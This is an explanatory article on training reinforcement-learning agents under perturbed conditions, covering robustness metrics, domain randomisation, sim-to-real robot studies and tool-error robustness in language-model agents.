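# Training AI agents under perturbed or degraded conditions: robustness and brittleness

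## What is perturbed, and how the effect is measured

Training under perturbed or degraded conditions means deliberately making an agent's task harder during reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves by trial and error. Developers add noise to the agent's sensors, weaken its motors, tire its simulated muscles or make its software tools fail. They usually want robustness, meaning performance that holds up when conditions differ from the standard task. The opposite is brittleness, a large loss of performance after a change that leaves the task just as solvable.

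Training agents under perturbed conditions predates deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and motors during learning, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) credits them with arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. Researchers still perturb training for much the same reason. Simulated practice is cheap and safe, but every simulator is inaccurate in some way, and an agent that has adapted to those inaccuracies tends to do worse on the real machine, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have since applied the same approach to agents without bodies, such as language models that call software tools.

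### The reinforcement learning loop

When a four-legged robot learns to cross a room, the world is at each moment in some state, which includes the position and speed of every limb, the grip of the floor and the charge in the battery. The robot receives an observation, here the readings from its joint sensors and camera. Its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network, turns what it has observed into an action, such as a target angle for each joint. The dynamics are the rules by which the state changes after an action, and they include friction, mass and motor strength. The designers also define a reward, a number that scores each step, such as distance gained minus energy spent. This loop repeats until the robot arrives, falls over or runs out of time, and one such run is called an episode.

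The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes early rewards count more than late ones. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average return over many episodes.

The observation rarely includes the whole state. The robot's sensors measure joint angles but not the friction of the floor. This is called partial observability, and it matters a great deal under perturbation because sensors often don't measure the quantity that changed. A policy that keeps a record of recent observations may still infer the change, for example that the floor is probably slick because the foot slipped twice.

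A language-model agent runs the same loop on text. The observation is the user's request and a list of available tools, the action is a call to one of those tools, and the dynamics are whatever the tool does in response, including timing out.

### Where a perturbation enters

A perturbation is a deliberate change to what the agent observes, does or acts upon, compared with the standard version of the task (the clean condition). *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks in which small modules apply such changes at different points in the loop between agent and environment. An observation module may add noise to the true state, and the policy picks an action based on the resulting observation. An action module may then distort that action before it reaches the environment, which may itself be altered. This section covers six places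 where a perturbation can be applied.

- Observations. A fogged windscreen leaves the road as it was and spoils the view of it. For a robot this might be noise on the joint readings.
- Actions. A keyboard that drops letters turns a correct intention into a wrong result. The robot's counterpart is a motor command that arrives slightly off.
- Dynamics, including the body. Walking on ice, or with a heavy rucksack, means that the usual step no longer has the usual effect. Gu and colleagues change gravity, wind and even the length of a simulated robot's torso.
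- The reward signal. A teacher marks some right answers wrong, and the pupil has to learn anyway.
- Other agents. A second cook keeps reaching for the same pan. One of the *Robust Gymnasium* tasks has a robot arm opening a door while another arm gets in its way.
- The starting state. A driver has to park from a crooked angle instead of a straight one. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniPiano*, a benchmark of simulated hands playing the piano, shift the hands away from their normal position before the piece begins.

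An agent's situation can change without a distributional shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos et al., 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The scene changes at every step, but there is no shift because the rule that generates it stays the same. If the obstacles start moving two cells per step, or at random, the dynamics have changed.

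The borders between the six places are partly a matter of convention, and researchers draw them differently. Wibowo and colleagues class noise on the motor command as a change to the dynamics, on the grounds that the policy's own choice is intact and only its effect differs. Gu and colleagues give it its own category. The label "reward" is the most misleading. In *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tool-using language models, a "reward" perturbation is misleading text about a tool's cost or speed. The agent reads this text, and no training score changes. It is therefore safer to classify a perturbation by what the experimenters altered than by its label.

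Noise in the reward matters only for agents that are still learning. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) points out that the reward function is used only during training, so a corrupted reward poses no robustness problem for a finished policy.

Perturbations also differ in timing. They can stay fixed for an episode, vary at every step or occur intermittently. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, noise every 50 steps reduced return more than the same noise every 100 steps.

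Simulated fatigue is a loss of strength that grows with the agent's exertion and recovers with rest. An impairment, such as a weak motor or a dead sensor, does not depend on effort. This distinction affects learning because an agent can delay fatigue by moving efficiently, but efficient movement does not repair a motor. In most of this literature, "stress" means a heavy load or a harsh test, not an emotion.

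### Perturbing the training, or only the test

Robustness research includes two different kinds of experiment. In one, the experimenters train a policy in the clean condition, freeze it and then perturb the test, which measures how fragile ordinary training leaves an agent. In the other, they perturb the training itself and check whether that helped. Gu and colleagues perturb only the test in their "post-training" setting, and both the training and the test in their "in-training" setting.

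Wibowo and colleagues' tabulated results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, illustrate the size of the effect when perturbations are applied only at test time. A policy trained in the clean condition with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common default algorithm) had a return of 5751 in that condition. Its return was 901 with random noise of standard deviation 0.10 on its observations, and 3790 with noise of the same standard deviation on its actions. The robustness drop, clean performance minus perturbed performance for the same policy, was therefore 4850 for observation noise and 1961 for action noise.

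Equal standard deviations do not make two disturbances equally strong, as Wibowo and colleagues warn, so the ranking does not show that agents are more sensitive to perturbed observations than to perturbed actions. It also does not carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that PPO's piano playing suffered most from perturbed actions and displaced starting hand positions, while changes to gravity and friction generally did less harm. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that garbled or reworded text lowered accuracy by under 5 percentage points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading tool descriptions by about 40. A claim that an agent is robust means little unless it specifies the perturbation and its strength.

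Return is also a fairly insensitive measure, because it can stay the same when behaviour changes. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) applied eight kinds of perturbation to each of 21 frozen HalfCheetah policies, 168 trials in all, and checked whether the reward moved outside its normal range. It did in only 44% of trials. Some of the misses were cases, such as moderate sensor noise, in which the policy partly compensated. A monitor designed by their own company detected 89%, but the comparison deserves some caution because that monitor raised an alarm if any one of four quantities strayed, whereas the reward monitor tracked only one.

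### Four scores and a fifth

Testing whether perturbed training helped requires two policies and two tests. The returns in this table are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| Invented returns | Tested clean | Tested perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained policy | 90 | 50 |
| Perturbed-trained policy | 84 | 75 |

Each column compares the two policies in one condition. The perturbed-trained policy scores 6 points lower in the clean condition (90 − 84), which is its clean cost, and 25 points higher under perturbation (75 − 50). Each row gives one policy's robustness drop, which is 40 points for the clean-trained policy and 9 for the perturbed-trained policy. Retention is the share of clean performance that a policy keeps under perturbation. The clean-trained policy retains 50/90, or about 56%, and the perturbed-trained policy retains 75/84, or about 89%.

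Whether perturbed training is worthwhile depends on how often the perturbation occurs in use. If it affects a share $p$ of episodes, the clean-trained policy averages $90 - 40p$ and the perturbed-trained policy averages $84 - 9p$. The perturbed-trained policy has the higher average when $p$ exceeds 6/31, or about 19%. This assumes that the average is what matters. If one bad fall wrecks a robot that took a year to build, the owner will accept the lower clean score even when perturbations are much rarer.

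Training under perturbation can lower an agent's performance in clean, unperturbed conditions, as the older control literature would lead one to expect. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018), which proposes random input perturbations during training, describes a trade-off between robustness and performance. The drop is not inevitable, though. On HalfCheetah, PPO policies that Gu and colleagues trained with noisy rewards had returns of 6812 and 6351 when tested clean, against 5751 for the policy trained without noise. This is weak evidence, because it covers one algorithm on one task and Wibowo and colleagues decline to infer statistical significance from such averages.

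Drops and retention can both make a poor policy look robust. A policy that scores 10 in every condition has no robustness drop and retains 100%. In Wibowo and colleagues' reanalysis of published results from a driving simulator, a training method called DrQ kept about 60% of its reference return in the hardest weather, while one called SRM kept about 49%. DrQ looks more robust by this measure, but its return was 23, compared with 45 for SRM. Raw scores therefore need to be reported alongside the percentages.

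Suppose the perturbed-trained policy in the invented table was trained with sensor noise, and that it scores 55 when tested with a weakened motor instead. The weakened motor is a held-out perturbation, a kind or strength that appears in testing but never in training. The policy's robustness drop is now 29, compared with 9 under the familiar noise, and its retention is 65% instead of 89%. The earlier score of 75 correctly measured how well the policy copes with the noise it trained on, but was much too high as an estimate of its robustness in general.

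The perturbed-trained policy's score of 55 with the weak motor also needs to be compared with the clean-trained policy's score on the same test. If the clean-trained policy scores 50, perturbed training added 5 points, and the break-even share rises from 19% to 6/11, about 55%, provided weak motors are the only trouble in use. If the clean-trained policy scores 60, perturbed training lowered the score on both tests. Held-out results for the perturbed-trained policy alone don't distinguish these cases.

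Zhou and colleagues ran something close to the full design. They compared two versions of a language model with 3 billion parameters, alike in code and settings, one trained on clean examples and one on perturbed ones. The training perturbations covered wording, duplicate or distracting tools, and misleading tool descriptions. Runtime errors they kept out of training on purpose, as the held-out test. In the clean condition the two models were level, with accuracies of 63.8% and 64.3% and a margin of error of 6.5 points on each, so there was no measurable clean cost. Subtracting their published drops from those figures gives the rest:

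| Accuracy | Clean | Perturbation kinds in training (average of three) | Runtime errors (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained model | 64% | 43% | 32% |
| Perturbed-trained model | 64% | 48% | 41% |

The perturbed-trained model did worse on the held-out errors than on the average of the familiar perturbations, as in the invented case. But its gain over the clean-trained model was larger on the held-out errors, about 9 points against 5. This is partly because the familiar average includes reworded text, which barely affected either model's performance and so left little to gain. The reported headline retention of roughly three quarters matches the average over the three familiar kinds alone. Including the held-out runtime errors lowers it to about 72%.

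## Domain randomisation and its relation to other perturbations

Domain randomisation means training an agent in many versions of an environment, whose settings a program draws at random from a chosen distribution. The settings may be physical, such as the mass of a robot's arm, or visual, such as the colour of the walls. According to *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), it has become the de facto tool for sim-to-real transfer. Researchers define the term differently, though. Muratore and colleagues include random changes to observations and actions as well as to the simulator, which would cover much of what the previous section listed. Whether a tiring muscle or a broken software tool also counts as domain randomisation depends on how the method works.

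### The objective and the training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent maximises its average return in one environment. Domain randomisation adds a second average, over environments. Let $\xi$ stand for one complete set of settings, for example a floor friction of 0.4, an arm mass of 3 kg and a camera tilted by two degrees. Let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution that the designers have chosen for these settings. The aim is then to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

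$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid \pi, \xi\,\big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average and $G$ is the return of one episode. The inner average is over everything that varies by chance when the settings are fixed, such as where the robot starts. The outer average is over the settings. If a policy's average return is 90 on a dry floor, 80 on a dusty one and 40 on a wet one, and the three floors are equally likely, then $J$ is 70. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same objective for a very different machine, a powertrain.

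The training loop has four steps.

1. A program draws one set of settings $\xi$ from $p(\xi)$ and configures the simulator with it.
2. The policy runs an episode in that simulator, usually without access to $\xi$.
3. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher returns become more likely.
4. The program draws a new $\xi$ and the loop starts again.

Training over many random draws approximates the outer average, so nobody has to calculate it exactly. In practice, engineers run many simulators in parallel, each with its own draw, and update the policy on the pooled results.

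Drawing the settings once per episode is the most common choice, although Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. The reasons for it are mostly practical. Redrawing everything at every step makes the returns much noisier and can create physically impossible scenes. In an example from Muratore and colleagues, the program changes the size of each cube in a stack mid-episode but not its position, so the cubes end up overlapping or hanging in the air.

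### What the range guarantees, and what the average hides

Suppose engineers don't know the friction of a warehouse floor but are confident that it lies between 0.3 and 1.0. They could measure it and tune the simulator to match, or they could use domain randomisation and train the policy across the whole range. With randomisation, the real floor only has to resemble one of the simulated ones. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) makes the strong claim that if the range covers the true dynamics, the policy will be able to perform under them.

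That is too strong as a guarantee. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved a weaker one in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They assume that the real environment is one of the simulated ones, that the agent doesn't know which, and that training finds the policy with the best average performance across them. If the set of simulated environments is finite, this policy's shortfall from the optimal policy for the real environment grows no faster than about $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 makes $\sqrt{H}$ only ten times larger, so the bound on the shortfall per step falls to roughly a tenth. The bound is tighter when the environments are clearly distinguishable. Intuitively, the agent spends its early steps finding out which environment it is in and acts nearly optimally from then on, which requires a policy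 with some memory.

The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited time, so that no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this condition in which the shortfall is proportional to the length of the episode, which is about as bad as it can be. Many real tasks don't meet the condition. For example, a robot that learns how slippery the floor is by falling down a staircase can't go back and use what it learned.

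The guarantee also weakens as the range includes more candidate simulators. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that Chen and colleagues' bound grows as $N^3 \log N$ with the number $N$ of candidates, so doubling the candidates multiplies it by more than eight. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be smaller. The number of candidates still matters because the loss can be concentrated in one environment. If a policy falls short by an average of 1 point across $N$ equally likely environments, it could fall short by $N$ points in one of them and by nothing in the rest.

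A policy can have the best average score and still fail in rare conditions. In an invented example, 5% of the training floors are icy. Policy A scores 100 on ordinary floors but always falls on ice and scores 0 there. Policy B walks more carefully and scores 94 everywhere. A averages 95 and B averages 94, so an algorithm that maximises the average will select A. A robot using A will then fall on the icy floor of a cold store, even though the training range included ice. If 10% of the training floors were icy, A's average would drop to 90 and B would be selected instead. The distribution of training conditions therefore matters as well as their range, because it determines how much each condition counts towards the average.

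The same problem affects safety limits, according to As and colleagues. Engineers can require that an unwanted outcome, such as collisions, stays below a cap on average across the simulated settings, but this average may underestimate how often it happens in the real environment. To correct for this, they run each action through several copies of the simulator with different settings and add a penalty wherever the copies' predictions differ. On a four-legged robot, these differences spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped. The penalty may also make the agent avoid situations that are safe in reality and uncertain only in simulation.

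Pessimism doesn't always beat averaging. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compared three ways of scoring plans for pushing a block under randomised simulator settings. The optimistic score generally did best, followed by the average and then the pessimistic score. The proposed explanation is that good plans are rare in such tasks, and pessimism makes the regions around them look smaller, so the search has less information to guide it. The ranking may not carry over to training, because the study tested a planner that repeatedly searched for new plans as it acted, not a trained policy.

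The benefit of domain randomisation seems to extend somewhat beyond the range of conditions used in training, but it is hard to predict which conditions it will cover. Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with random dynamics and tested it on changes deliberately left out of the randomisation. With the maximum torque of one leg cut by half, it had a return of 8010, against 597 for a robot trained without randomisation. On a soft floor into which its feet sank, however, it did worse than the unrandomised robot, with a return of 508 against 1368. Each figure is the best of three training runs, so a typical run may well have a lower return.

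### From random pictures to random physics

Recent methods change the simulator's own parameters, which Muratore and colleagues say distinguishes them from the sensor and motor noise of the 1990s. Early deep-learning examples changed only the simulated world's appearance.

Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a single-camera drone to fly along corridors using only simulated images. They randomised the wall textures, lighting and furniture of the simulated corridors and did not aim for photographic realism. In one university building, the drone flew 164 metres with 6 collisions, while a simpler controller had 13 over almost the same distance. Both controllers had learned from randomised images, so this comparison tests the learning algorithm, not randomisation.

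A second test did isolate the effect of randomisation. Sadeghi and Levine trained several networks to mark the obstacle-free parts of an image and compared them on 620 real images. The network trained on random textures and lighting beat one trained on the same corridors with fixed textures. It also beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a building where some of the test images were taken. Even with this variety, the drone crashed into a reflective glass door, and its training had included nothing similar.

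Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied domain randomisation to a task that needs precision. They trained a network to locate objects on a table, using simulated images with random colours, lights and camera positions, and up to ten irrelevant objects in view. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". On real images, the average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot that combined the network's estimates with ordinary motion-planning software picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The network was an object detector rather than a policy, since it chose no actions.

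Some kinds of variety helped much more than others. When Tobin and colleagues left irrelevant objects out of training, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Leaving out random image noise raised it only to 1.9 cm.

### Pushing a puck with a miscalibrated simulator

Randomising colours does not help if the simulator inaccurately models what happens when a robot pushes an object. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore randomised the simulator's physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). They credit Antonova and colleagues with randomising friction and delay earlier, to teach a robot to pivot an object in its gripper.

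In Peng and colleagues' task, a robot arm with seven joints must push a puck to a random target on a table. An attempt succeeds if the puck ends up within 7 cm of the target. The reward is 0 when the puck is at the target and −1 at every other step, with no credit for getting closer. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the joints and the puck, but no camera image. The researchers did little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently given the same commands.

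They randomised 95 parameters in total, counting each joint and each segment of the arm separately. The main ranges were wide:

| Setting, drawn once per episode | Training range |
|---|---|
| Mass of each arm segment | 0.25 to 4 times the default |
| Damping of each joint (resistance to motion) | 0.2 to 20 times the default |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real one: about 0.2 kg) |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 |
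| Height of the table | 73 to 77 cm |
| Strength of the joint controller's corrections | 0.5 to 2 times the default |

Two further disturbances changed at every step. The time between actions was 0.04 seconds plus a random delay, and each sensor reading included random noise equal to about 5% of its usual variation. Training took about 100 million samples, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

| Success rate | Simulation, random settings | Real robot |
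|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |
| Simpler network, randomised training | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
| Simpler network, no randomisation | 51% | 0% (10 trials) |

The full method lost only 2 percentage points on the real robot, which is within the margin of error. The two lower rows show the effect of randomisation alone, with about 8 successes in 12 trials against none in 10. Comparing the full method's 89% with the 0% in the bottom row doesn't isolate that effect, because the full method also used a network with memory. The samples are small, but if both policies were equally good, a difference as large as the one between the lower rows would occur less than once in 500 times. The simulated scores all come from randomised settings, so the experiment doesn't measure how much training with randomisation lowers performance in an unperturbed simulation.

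Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid. The success rate was 91%, about the same as before. They then repeated the training several times, each time leaving one thing unrandomised. On the real robot, success fell to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% without the random delay and 25% without the sensor noise. Tobin and colleagues could leave out noise with almost no loss of performance, but here it was essential. The delay and the noise, which mattered most, were also the only disturbances that changed at every step, so they are the least typical of domain randomisation.

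### Which perturbations are domain randomisation

The table compares the common perturbations in their usual form. Designers can vary most of the entries.

| Perturbation | What varies | When it changes | Do the agent's actions influence it? | Can the agent observe it? | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual randomisation | Textures, lights, camera position | Every image or every episode | No | Yes, in the image | Average |
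| Dynamics fixed for an episode | Mass, friction, damping | At the start of each episode | No | Only by inference from how things move | Average |
| Sensor or action noise | Errors in readings or commands | Every step | No | Only mixed in with the true signal | Average |
| Sudden motor failure | Strength of one motor | Once, partway through an episode | No, if the moment is random | Only by inference, unless a sensor reports it | Average |
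| Cumulative fatigue | Available strength | Every step, according to past effort | Yes | Only if the designers include it in the observation | Average |
| Tool errors | Timeouts, failed calls, wrong results | Every call | Partly, through the choice of tool and of retries | Usually, though a wrong result may look normal | Average |
| An adversary | Whatever the rules let it alter | Every step, every episode or at intervals | Yes, if it responds to the agent | Depends on what it alters | Worst case |

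A strict reading of the objective sets two conditions. First, the program must draw the settings from a distribution that doesn't depend on what the agent does, which is why $p(\xi)$ has no $\pi$ in it. Second, each draw must define a version of the environment, and training must maximise the average over those versions. Visual randomisation and randomised dynamics that stay fixed for an episode meet both conditions, so they are domain randomisation in the strict sense.

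Adding noise at every step resembles domain randomisation but is distinct from it. With sensor noise fixed at 5%, the agent meets the same noisy environment in every episode. If the noise level changes between episodes, the agent again trains on a family of environments. Peng and colleagues' experiment contains both cases. The extra delay varied at every step around an average drawn once per episode, whereas the sensor noise stayed at 5% throughout. Muratore and colleagues' broader definition of domain randomisation covers both, and the distinction may hardly matter to someone building a robot.

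Sudden motor failure is a borderline case of domain randomisation. If the program decides before the episode that the third motor will fail at step 400, the planned failure is a setting like any other and the strict definition applies. It still creates a new difficulty, because what the agent inferred about its body before step 400 is now wrong. If a hard landing makes the motor fail, the agent has helped to cause the failure, so the definition no longer fits. In 2021, Muratore and colleagues knew of no work in which an event triggered randomisation in this way.

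Tool errors behave much like noise. If every call fails with the same fixed probability, the language model faces a single unreliable environment. If the search tool is reliable in some episodes and very unreliable in others, the setup is domain randomisation over tools. The agent has more control than a robot with a noisy sensor, because it can retry a call or switch to another tool. These choices change how often it encounters errors, but not how reliable each tool is.

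Adversarial training differs from domain randomisation in two ways. An adversary chooses the disturbance instead of drawing it at random, and training aims at the worst case the adversary can find within its limits. Gu and colleagues describe the set-up as a two-player zero-sum game. In one of their versions, a language model reads the robot's current state and reward and supplies a false observation.

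Fatigue fails only the first condition, since training still maximises an average. If a program sets a motor to 70% strength at the start of an episode, a policy that sprints and a policy that strolls both keep 70% until the end. With a simulated muscle that tires, the sprinter may finish with 50% of its strength and the stroller with 95%. The designers can't specify the distribution of these values in advance, because they depend on how the policy uses the muscle. Training with muscles of random but constant strength gives the agent no reason to pace itself, because holding back never leaves it stronger later.

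Exarchos and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which a joint could apply less torque the faster it turned. The robot's movements therefore affected its strength, but the loss did not accumulate, because it disappeared as soon as the joint slowed down. Randomising the dynamics raised the return in this environment from 4980 to 5635, a far smaller gain than with the half-strength leg, although the unrandomised robot had also lost much less performance.

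Domain randomisation combines easily with degradation caused by the agent's own actions. For example, a designer can let a muscle tire with use and randomly sample its rates of fatigue and recovery for each episode. This is domain randomisation in the strict sense, because the agent trains across a family of environments with different rates.

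## Choosing what to randomise and how widely

Domain randomisation requires deciding which settings to vary and how far. If the range is too narrow, real conditions fall outside it and the policy may fail on the real machine. Too wide a range makes the policy train on conditions it will never meet, and it may become slow and overly cautious or not learn the task at all.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a cart that has to hold its position on a frictionless slope of unknown steepness. Suppose its motor can push with a force of half the cart's weight, enough to hold it on any slope up to 30 degrees. A policy trained only on slopes up to 10 degrees may let the cart slide down a 20-degree slope, even though the motor could hold it there. If the designers instead sample slopes evenly from flat to vertical, two thirds of them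 will be too steep for any policy to succeed, and most of the training will be wasted.

### Too little noise and too much

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested both errors on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across that senses nearby objects with infrared and can also measure light. They bred small neural networks by artificial evolution rather than reinforcement learning, scoring a population of networks in simulation and repeatedly replacing weak ones with altered offspring of strong ones.

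They measured how much the real sensors and motors fluctuate, then ran the simulator with no noise, with the measured amount and with twice that amount. At each level they evolved five controllers to avoid obstacles and five to drive towards a desk lamp, 30 in all. They scored each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation, and again for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched.

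| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level had the best average mark in every column. These averages are weak evidence, since the researchers judged performance by eye and each average covers only five controllers. Two individual failures are more informative.

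One controller that evolved without noise circled the arena indefinitely by always turning exactly ninety degrees. This scored well in the simulator, where identical situations produced identical movements. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off its circuit. It then ran into things because its network could not detect obstacles on one side.

Another controller failed because its simulator was too noisy. It steered towards the lamp using one sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels. In simulation, the doubled noise kept pushing both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real sensors' readings varied too little to do this, and the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall. The controller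 scored 7 for quality and 2 for match.

An agent can therefore come to depend on a perturbation. Here, the doubled noise was present in every simulated episode. If the researchers had used domain randomisation, drawing the noise level for each episode at random between zero and double, the trick would have failed in the low-noise episodes, and evolution would probably have discarded it.

The form of the noise matters as well as its size. Standard practice was to give each simulated sensor independent errors. *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality With Improved Models* (Meeden, 1998) found that some groups of real sensors err together, and that transfer improved when the simulator reproduced these shared errors.

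### Widening the range until the policy struggles

Measuring the noise was feasible for a Khepera, which Jakobi and colleagues considered far easier to simulate than most robots. It is much less feasible for a robot hand that turns the faces of a Rubik's cube, where every contact between finger and plastic has its own friction and give. For this task the company OpenAI developed automatic domain randomisation, which *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings measured on the real hand. A program then widens the range of each setting for as long as the policy copes. It repeats these steps:

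1. Pick one setting at random, such as the size of the cube, and one end of its current range.
2. Fix the setting at that end and draw all the other settings from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches before it drops the cube or runs out of time.
4. When enough results have accumulated for that end, average them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.

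Suppose the cube's width ranges from 5.5 to 5.9 cm and the thresholds are 10 and 20 goals. If the policy averages 24 goals with a 5.9 cm cube, the upper end moves to 6.0 cm. If it then averages only 8 at 6.0 cm, the upper end moves back. Between these tests, the policy trains on values sampled from across the current ranges.

OpenAI measured the overall breadth of $d$ ranges by the average logarithm of their widths:

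$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\big)$$

Here $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of the range for setting $i$. Doubling every width raises $\mathcal{H}$ by about 0.7. The ranges were very broad by the end of training on the cube. Simulated gravity, for example, varied from 6 to 14 m/s², although it is about 9.8 m/s² everywhere on Earth.

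OpenAI first tested the method on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a plain block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a drop or a timeout. The table shows each policy's average number of successes over 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand.

| Training ranges | Breadth $\mathcal{H}$ | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | −0.35 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
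| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longer and with more computing power | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, the longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fair comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the automatic ones after 13.8 days, because the two policies trained for the same time and differed only in how their ranges were set. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the automatic ranges led to roughly five times as many successes.

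The comparison shows that automatic widening can replace months of retuning whenever the hardware changes, but not that automatic ranges beat well-chosen manual ones. OpenAI had tuned the manual ranges for an earlier version of the hand and simulator. On that version, a policy trained with them averaged 18.8 successes, more than the 13.3 in the table. The same policy averaged only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again on the altered equipment.

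Breadth and training time also rise together in the table, so either could explain the improvement. To separate them, OpenAI trained new policies from scratch, each with its ranges fixed at one of four breadths from the table. Policies took longer to learn with wider fixed ranges, and gradual widening reached a high score sooner than any fixed range. OpenAI ran this test only in simulation. The results suggest that a range can be too wide for a policy early in training but suitable later, which is the usual argument for a curriculum.

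### What the hand did with the cube

In the cube trials, OpenAI gave the hand a sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube to carry out, so the trials tested handling and not puzzle-solving. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically as difficult as solving a scrambled one. Each policy had ten trials.

| Training ranges | How the system sensed the faces | Average successes | Completed half | Completed all |
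|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, about 2 weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, about 2 weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten trials, using a special cube that transmitted the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand never finished the sequence. However, no scrambled cube needs more than 26 quarter-turns, and OpenAI treats the 60% success rate as the rate for solving a cube that needs 15 rotations. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

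OpenAI also disturbed the real hand in ways not included in training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several rotations and flips under each disturbance, but OpenAI didn't count successes or failures, so the tests don't measure how much performance it lost. The results also don't show that broad randomisation alone made the hand robust, since the policy could use its memory to adjust to the cube it was holding.

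Without any randomisation in training, the network that located the cube in camera images had an average error in the cube's orientation of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. Randomisation raised the error on simulated images slightly, to 6.5 degrees, but reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, which made the network usable in reality.

### Letting a success rate set the limit

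Automatic domain randomisation spends a lot of its time at the edges of its ranges. Tiboni and colleagues put the share at half the training time in OpenAI's implementation. Their alternative, called DORAEMON, adjusts the whole distribution of settings at once. It looks for the most spread-out distribution under which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi)\ \ge\ \alpha$$

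Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of settings, $\mathcal{H}$ is its entropy (a measure of spread), $\theta$ are the policy's parameters, and $\alpha$ is the success rate the designers require.

The program predicts the policy's success rate under an untried distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run. If the proposed distribution would produce slippery floors twice as often as the current one, each past episode on a slippery floor counts double. This requires no extra test episodes, and Tiboni and colleagues report that DORAEMON consistently needed less simulated experience than OpenAI's method. The prediction can be too optimistic, so the program limits how far the distribution moves in one update. If the success rate still falls below $\alpha$, the program moves to a nearby distribution on which the policy does better.

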